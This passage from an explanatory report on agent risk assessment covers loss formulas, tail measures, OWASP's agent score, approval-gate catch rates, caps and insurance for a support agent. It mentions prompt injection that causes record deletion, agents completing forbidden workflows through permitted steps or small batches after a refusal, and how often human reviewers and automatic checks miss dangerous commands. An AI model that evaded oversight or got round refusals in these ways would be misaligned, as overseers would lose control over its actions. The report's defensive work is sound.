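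They conclude that companies with highly automated systems should shift spending from improving the model to controlling what it does. This may be good advice, but the formula alone doesn't support it. In the example above, preventing one of the ten attempts saves $300,000 before any recovery, because reviewers would have let through one in ten. If they let through nine in ten, preventing one attempt would save $2.7 million. Preventing mistakes is therefore worth more when controls are weak. The case for spending on controls depends on how cheaply a company can improve them.

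Their main illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set the chance of harm at 0.9 and the greatest exposure at $500 million, then work backwards:

$440 million ÷ (0.9 × $500 million) ≈ 0.98

They take this to mean that the release had a 98% chance of failing. The calculation treats the loss from one disaster as the average loss over all releases. If 98% of Knight's releases had failed this way, the firm would have collapsed long before. We can learn from one event how large a loss can be, but little about how often such losses happen.

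The automation level is also less precise than it looks. Srivastava and Sah rate three aspects of automation from 0 to 1 and use the highest. A system that makes its own decisions gets a 1 for authority, so Knight's fully autonomous trading should score 1, but they give it 0.9. Because only the highest rating counts, adding an emergency stop to the support agent wouldn't change its automation level, even though it could greatly reduce the harm. Directly measuring how many planted mistakes get through is better.

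### Measuring the tail

Steady small losses and a rare disaster can have the same expected loss. Two common measures describe the tail of the loss distribution, where the largest losses fall. The 99% quantile is the amount that losses stay at or below in 99% of cases. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulation from the first section covered 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each. In 3% of sessions, an attacker raised the chance of financial harm per step from 0.4% to 18%, cut recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. Some harmful actions were irreversible transfers with a median size of $80,000.

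| Measure of financial loss per session | Result |
|---|---|
| Product of the three factors' averages | $838 |
| True average | $1,775 |
| 99% quantile | $16,764 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | About $166,000 |
| 99.9% quantile | $373,084 |

Attacks make all three factors worse at once, so the true average loss per session is 2.1 times the product of the factors' averages. Attacks also account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Those sessions lose $166,000 on average, which contributes $1,660 to the overall average of $1,775, or about 94% of the total loss.

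The parameters are illustrative, so the difference between the two tail measures carries over to real agents, but the amounts do not. The quantile shows where the worst 1% begins, but not how large the losses get beyond that point. When Nagaraj and Lee added controls to the simulation, the 99% quantile fell below a limit of $2,500, but expected shortfall never did, because review made the irreversible transfers rarer without making each one smaller.

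The worst 1% of the support agent's sessions in a year amounts to 10,000 sessions. These are the bulk deletion, all ten data leaks, all 3,000 wrong refunds and 6,989 misfiled tickets. With no recovery, they cost $3.41 million in total, an average of $341 per session.

| Measure per session | With the bulk deletion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 99% quantile | $5 | $5 |
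| Average loss | $3.48 | $0.48 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $341 | $41 |

The 99% quantile of cost per session is the cost of a misfiled ticket, and it would be the same if the agent could not delete anything. The 99% quantile of annual cost does reflect deletions. If deletions occur independently, it is $12.5 million, the cost of a year with four of them, and the expected shortfall is $13.8 million. A company should therefore always state the period a tail measure covers.

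Quantiles can also mislead when a company adds up the risks of several agents. Suppose two agents each have a 0.6% chance of losing $1 million in a year, independently. The 99% quantile for each is zero, but the chance that at least one has a loss is about 1.2%, so the quantile for the pair is $1 million. Expected shortfall doesn't have this problem, because the sum of the agents' separate values is never less than the value for the group. In this example, it is $600,000 for each agent and about $1 million for the pair.

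The main weakness of expected shortfall is that it depends on the rarest events, which tests usually miss. A test of 10,000 support sessions has about a 90% chance of containing neither a data leak nor a deletion. In that case, the worst 100 sessions would be about 30 wrong refunds and 70 misfiled tickets, and the expected shortfall would be $21.50 instead of $341. The company has to add the deletion to the calculation, using its own estimates of frequency and cost.

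### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, is developing a scoring system specifically for AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March 2026. OWASP starts with a flaw's score from 0 to 10 under CVSS, the standard system for rating security flaws. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

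- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictable behaviour
- opacity
- lasting memory
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

The factors fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

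The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose a hidden instruction in a ticket can make the support agent delete customer records. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8, the factors add up to 6, and someone has demonstrated the attack. The uplift is then 2 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.16, which brings the final score to 9.2, or Critical. Strong safeguards would lower the final score to 6.1, or Medium.

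The system sensibly gives no credit for a safeguard that nobody has shown to work. It also helps a company choose a fix, since a large uplift on a minor flaw means the company should restrict the agent as well as patch the software. OWASP warns against averaging the scores, because they are ordinal, and says to treat scores in the same severity band as equal.

The scores do little to rank the most serious findings. The first four worked examples score 9.9, 9.7, 9.4 and 10.0, so all four are Critical and effectively tied. This happens because a high CVSS score leaves little room for an uplift.

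The ten factors do not include reversibility. A tested restore might count as a safeguard, but even the strongest safeguards reduce the score by only a third. OWASP calls this limit provisional and says the designers chose it by consensus, not from data. Because the system rates security flaws, it has no natural way to score a deletion that the agent causes without an attacker, or the misfiled tickets and wrong refunds. It is more useful for sorting security findings than for ranking all of an agent's failures.

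### Objections to severity scores

Severity ratings are partly a matter of opinion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates twelve example failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and how easily someone could detect the failure in time. An agent that sends spam to get more email replies is rated Critical, while one that deletes active files because their names contain "old" is rated only High. Another assessor could easily reverse these two ratings. Syed and colleagues describe all the ratings as illustrative and unvalidated.

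A partial remedy is to anchor each level to something people can check, such as dollars, records or hours without service. The military standard does this with its monetary thresholds. If the support company defined its top level as any loss above $1 million, two assessors who disagreed would have to explain which cost they estimated differently. Anchors make disagreements easier to find and settle, but they don't remove them, as the low agreement on which tool actions were reversible showed.

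People rating severity are also tempted to imagine the worst. Someone who wants money for a safety project can describe a disaster for almost any failure, and raters don't want to give a low score to a failure that later proves serious. All twelve ratings in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* are Critical or High, partly because the paper assumes a high-stakes setting. A company can't use severity ratings to decide which failures to address first if every failure is rated severe.

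Ranges are a good defence against this. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells risk estimates, recommends calculating the loss at plausible extremes and saying which inputs are based only on judgement. For the bulk deletion, the engineers' estimates ranged from once in 100 years to once a year. With recoverability at 0.72, the expected loss is between $8,400 and $840,000 a year.

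That range is too wide to give a firm ranking, but the company can work out where the ranking changes. The deletion ranks above the data leaks if it happens more than about once every four years, or once every 15 years if the restore doesn't work. The company can ask whether a deletion every 15 years is plausible, which is much easier than estimating the exact frequency. It also has a strong reason to test the restore before debating the other estimates.

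Counting one disaster several times can also inflate a total. A list might include hidden instructions, expired passwords and ambiguous clean-up requests as three risks of $3 million each, although all three lead to the same deletion. Safety Margins' *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* recommends separating causes, events and impacts, and estimating a frequency and a realistic range of losses for each event. The deletion would then appear once, and the company would add up the frequencies of its three causes.

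The hardest objection, raised in the first section, is that a single total adds unlike harms. Nagaraj and Lee respond by setting a limit for each kind of harm. In their simulation, the expected shortfall must stay below $2,500 for financial loss and below 6 on separate indexes for data exposure and compliance. They also set a separate limit on the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The treasury would be responsible for the financial limit and the head of information security for the data limit.

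Kovrr instead wants one figure in currency, because a board has to compare agents with everything else that needs money. Each approach suits some harms. Refunds and lost working hours have obvious prices, so there is little reason to keep them separate. The $20,000 price for a data leak covers some real costs, such as investigating and notifying the customer, but it is a poor measure of the harm to that customer.

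The support company could therefore rank its financial losses in dollars and set a separate limit on the number of customers whose data it exposes. With ten leaks a year and a limit of two, it would have to act on the leaks even though the deletion ranks higher in dollars. The limit of two is still a value judgement, and if the company can't afford to fix both problems at once, someone has to decide which to fix first.

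## Setting permissions, approvals and limits from the results

A ranking tells the support company which failures to work on first, but the agent's software needs a rule for each action. The company has four options:

- Allow the action, if one failure costs little or a tested undo exists.
- Allow it with a cap, if the action is useful in small amounts and expensive in bulk.
- Require a person's approval, if the action is rare, a mistake is expensive, and a reviewer could tell a good request from a bad one.
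- Make it impossible, if the agent doesn't need it or the company couldn't accept the loss even once.

One tool may need several rules, because it can be harmless in one use and disastrous in another.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move a ticket | Allow | The agent can move it back |
| Refund up to $200 | Allow, up to a daily total | A wrong refund costs $60 on average |
| Refund more than $200 | Require approval | The customer may not return the money |
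| Send customers their own data | Allow, after software checks the recipient | Nobody can recall the message |
| Send customer data to anyone else | Make impossible | Support work doesn't need it |
| Delete duplicate records | Allow, up to 500 an hour | The loss grows with each record |
| Delete more than 500 an hour | Require approval and a separate login | Large clean-ups are rare |
| Shorten backup retention | Make impossible | The agent never needs it |

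The company can work out a cap from the loss it is willing to accept:

Cap per hour = acceptable loss ÷ (hours until someone stops the agent × cost per record)

If the acceptable loss is $30,000, each affected record loses $10, and it takes six hours for someone to notice a problem, the cap is 500 records an hour. If nobody would notice for 63 hours over a weekend, the cap is only about 48 records an hour. A lower cap at night and at weekends would therefore make sense.

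### The argument that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee argue that if harm is irreversible and larger than the company's limit, only the last option is good enough. They support this with a theorem about expected shortfall.

Suppose an irreversible action happens in a share *p* of sessions and costs at least θ each time. The limit applies to the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. If the company has no preventive control, then

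Expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, *p* ÷ 0.01)

In their example, θ is $50,000 and *p* is 0.594%. The irreversible losses then make up 59.4% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss there is at least $29,700, well above the company's limit of $2,500. The simulated shortfall is higher still, at about $148,000, because most of the losses are well above $50,000. The cheapest acceptable set of controls makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible.

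The theorem depends on the assumption that neither review nor backups affect the irreversible action. This is reasonable for backups and for review after the action. But an approval gate holds the action until a person consents, so a reviewer can stop it by refusing. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this. If review stops a share *q* of the actions, the bound shrinks to (1 − *q*) times its former size, and review can partly replace prevention.

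To bring losses down from $148,000 to $2,500, reviewers at the approval gate would have to stop about 98.3% of the irreversible actions, even if the agent caused no other losses.

A separate simulation in the same work does let review intercept irreversible actions. Reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check, but they can't check every action when many need review at once. Review alone leaves about 660 irreversible events per million sessions. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows why a per-session limit can mislead. The simulation's limit of one event per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000 events a year at the support agent's volume.

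Preventive controls can fail too, so a company should test a block the same way it tests a reviewer, by counting how many forbidden actions get through.

### How often people catch a bad request

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop works only if that person knows what the agent can do, sees what it is doing, has control over it and can intervene in time. Without these conditions, approval is nominal, and the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures that other people's decisions caused.

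It can be hard to see what an agent did, even on a simple task. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Their own fieldwork was in a single computational biology laboratory and doesn't include approval rates, but other recent studies do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This high rate doesn't prove that users aren't checking, since most commands are probably safe. A better test used 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when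 it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less about damaging it.

People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

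Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake. But choosing "ask" had only postponed the decision, and a company that requires approval for every action it hasn't decided on may get the same result.

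*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look fine on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

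The researchers showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for those who saw the user's instructions and a full log in time order. Volunteers who saw the same facts arranged to show what the action would do approved 24%, but the difference between 32.5% and 24% could be due to chance.

The table applies these results to the support agent's uncapped bulk deletion. It assumes one attempt a year and a loss of $3 million whenever the gate fails.

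| Gate | Share of bad requests stopped | Expected loss from D |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Anthropic's test | 14% | $2.6 million |
| Ordinary prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study | 45% | $1.65 million |
| Approval of every action in Yan's study | 60% | $1.2 million |
| Arranged evidence in Hossain and colleagues' study | 76% | $730,000 |
| Anthropic's automatic check | 89% | $330,000 |

None of the studies involved deleting customer records, so these amounts are only a rough guide. The lowest rate comes from the study with the rarest bad requests, and they would be even rarer in real use. A gate would have to stop 99% of attempts to match the $30,000 cost of a deletion with the cap and six-hour detection.

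Nagaraj and Lee's advice holds up better than their theorem. A gate can intercept an irreversible action, but none of these gates did so reliably enough to protect against a $3 million loss.

Adding a person after an automatic check may not help much either. Anthropic's check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%). The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

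Approval is still worthwhile for actions that a company can neither cap nor forbid, such as a large refund. Requests for approval should be rare and should show what the approver needs to know to decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts show whether anyone could recover from the action. For a large clean-up, the support agent's request could give the number of records affected, the reason and the date of the last successful restore test.

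It may also help to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those users may simply have preferred another approach, but they were at least reading the plans.

A refusal has to apply to the outcome as well as the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem that an agent may find another way to do what a person has refused. If a reviewer turns down a bulk deletion, the agent shouldn't be able to delete the same records in small batches.

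### The cost of approval

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 33 seconds with the arranged evidence, compared with 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt. People also approved fewer of the legitimate requests, 86% compared with 92%.

Suppose the support company had a person approve one outgoing message in each of its million sessions. At 33 seconds each, this would take about 9,200 hours a year. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $275,000, more than the $200,000 lost to the data leaks. If reviewers refused 14% of legitimate messages, about 140,000 customers would also wait longer for an answer. Having software compare customer numbers and send only the mismatches to a person would be much cheaper.

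Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the running cost of a case:

Cost per case = cost of an automatic decision × number of decisions + extra cost of a human decision × number of decisions sent to a person

One approach sends a decision to a person if past records contain too few similar cases, if the usual next step is unclear, or if a lot of money is involved. If a case has ten decisions at one cent each, sending one of them to a person at 50 cents raises the cost from 10 cents to 59 cents. The approach was tested on records of 251,734 purchasing cases.

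A longer version of the formula adds the same penalty for every automatic mistake, so for the support agent, a misfiled ticket would count as much as a bulk deletion. The company should instead use the expected cost of each kind of failure.

People also bypass permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of the coding agent's users have turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently expand the agent's permissions.

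Inadequate user review can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Some reports had both problems.

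Frequent approval prompts are therefore themselves a risk. Requiring approval for every write caused nearly 1,900 pauses in the 1,209 ordinary runs of the reversibility replay. A company with that rule could expect its staff to stop reading the prompts.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate on an agent using a small, older model. The gate reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the gate had incomplete logs and blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate, only 77% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

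### Owners and reassessment

Each limit needs an owner who answers for the harm it controls. Nagaraj and Lee don't let the owners of the financial, data and compliance limits trade one kind of harm for another. A proposal to accept more data exposure in return for smaller financial losses goes to a risk committee or the board. The board, the lawyers or a regulator sets the limits that nobody may trade away.

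They also separate three jobs. The team that deploys the agent runs it, an independent risk team sets the standard it must meet, and auditors check both. At the support company, this would stop the team under pressure to answer tickets faster from raising its own deletion cap.

Passi and Singh want companies to specify who can stop an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records and challenge its output, and to give those people the time and training to do so. In the deletion example, the losses would continue all weekend if the employee who noticed the deletion on a Saturday had to wait until Monday for permission to stop the agent.

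Reid and colleagues point out that a company can impose controls on every agent in a system only if it governs them all. In a shared marketplace, where agents from different organisations interact, the company depends on agreed rules, and on the open internet there may be none. If customers start sending their own agents to deal with support, the company can still limit what its own agent does, but it can't control what the customers' agents send.

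Nagaraj and Lee call for revalidation whenever the base model changes, including when the vendor updates it. They warn that changing a prompt or tool can also alter every part of the risk at once, and that a new type of attack should prompt a review. The company may not have to repeat the whole process each time.

| Change | What to reassess first |
|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | How often the agent attempts harmful actions, and whether reviewers and monitors still catch them |
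| New tool or permission | Reversibility and blast radius |
| New connection to another agent | What the agent can now reach through it |
| New attack or near miss | Frequency, and whether the existing limits would stop it |
| Fewer staff on nights or weekends | Time to notice, and the cap that depends on it |

A cap in the database has an advantage here, because a model update can't change it.

### What insurers ask for and exclude

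Insurance can cover some of the remaining loss, but AI cover is still patchy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most of it is "silent", meaning an ordinary policy covers AI losses only because it doesn't mention them. Since January 2026, however, standard wording has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed their own exclusions.

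Some insurers now sell AI-specific policies with limits of up to $50 million. These policies cover losses from problems such as data leaks and false statements by a model, but they are expensive and often narrow.

The plan also recommends excluding losses that start with a failure at the model's vendor, because one bad update could affect thousands of policyholders at once. It notes that a model's mistake can be hard to distinguish from a mistake in how the customer set it up, especially without good logs. If a vendor's update caused the support agent's bulk deletion, the insurance policy of the company using the agent might not pay.

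Many of the questions the plan suggests for insurers concern severity and control:

- Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out?
- Who manages its risks, and what powers do they have?
- How often do people override it?
- Can the company show that it can reverse changes?
- Does it record near misses?

A low override rate could mean that the agent performs well or that nobody is checking its work, so an insurer should also ask how many planted mistakes the reviewers catch.

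The plan also mentions the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. The support agent has all three. To follow the rule strictly, the company could limit the agent to drafting replies and requests, which separate software would check and carry out.

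To calculate the suggested premium, an insurer adjusts the expected loss for the system, the sector and the risk of many claims at once, then divides the result by one minus its profit margin. With no adjustments and a 20% margin, covering the uncapped deletion would cost $3.75 million a year, compared with $37,500 for the capped one. By comparison, cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

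The plan provides for quarterly tests and a full audit every year. Many of the people who wrote it work for insurers or for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so they have an interest in the market growing. Insurance also only pays money, so a company's policy doesn't make a customer any safer once a stranger has their address.

### The support agent after the changes

With the cap and six-hour detection, a bulk deletion costs $30,000 even if the company restores nothing. At one deletion a year, the expected loss from all failures falls from $3.48 million to $510,000.

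Data leaks are now the largest item, at 39% of the total. Nobody can undo them and approving every message costs too much, so the company limits what the agent can send. The agent can open only the current customer's records and send data only to the address on file. Software compares the customer numbers before each message is sent. The last column assumes that these limits and the check stop nine of the ten leaks.

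| Failure | At the start | With the cap and six-hour detection | With the message limit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misfiled ticket | $100,000 | $100,000 (20%) | $100,000 (30%) |
| B: wrong refund | $180,000 | $180,000 (35%) | $180,000 (55%) |
| C: one customer's data sent to another | $200,000 | $200,000 (39%) | $20,000 (6%) |
| D: bulk deletion | $3,000,000 | $30,000 (6%) | $30,000 (9%) |
| Total | $3,480,000 | $510,000 | $330,000 |

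The error rate is 2.3% in all three columns.

Six hours is a target that the company should check against its drills. At the average delay in those drills, a deletion would cost at least $53,000. A cap that also failed once in 100 attempts would add about $30,000 a year. Neither of these would change the order of the next repairs.

An average of one leak a year is within the company's limit of two, but if leaks occur independently, about 8% of years will have three or more.

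Misfiled tickets and wrong refunds now account for 85% of the expected loss. These mistakes are frequent but minor, so the error rate has become a good guide to what to fix next, as long as the limits on deletions and messages stay in place.

### A checklist for judging another firm's assessment

1. Does the list of actions cover everything the agent's credentials allow, including permissions it never uses?
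2. When did someone last test a restore, using whose access, and how much came back?
3. What is the most that one failure could cost, and what outside the model enforces that limit?
4. How long did staff take to notice planted failures at night and at weekends, and how many did they miss?
5. What range of frequencies did the firm use for disasters it has never seen, and would its decisions change within that range?
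6. Which irreversible actions depend on a person's approval, and what share of planted bad requests did reviewers refuse?
7. Who can stop the agent on a Sunday night, and can the team that runs it raise its own limits?
8. Which harms does the insurance exclude?
9. What has changed in the model, prompts, tools or permissions since the date of the assessment?
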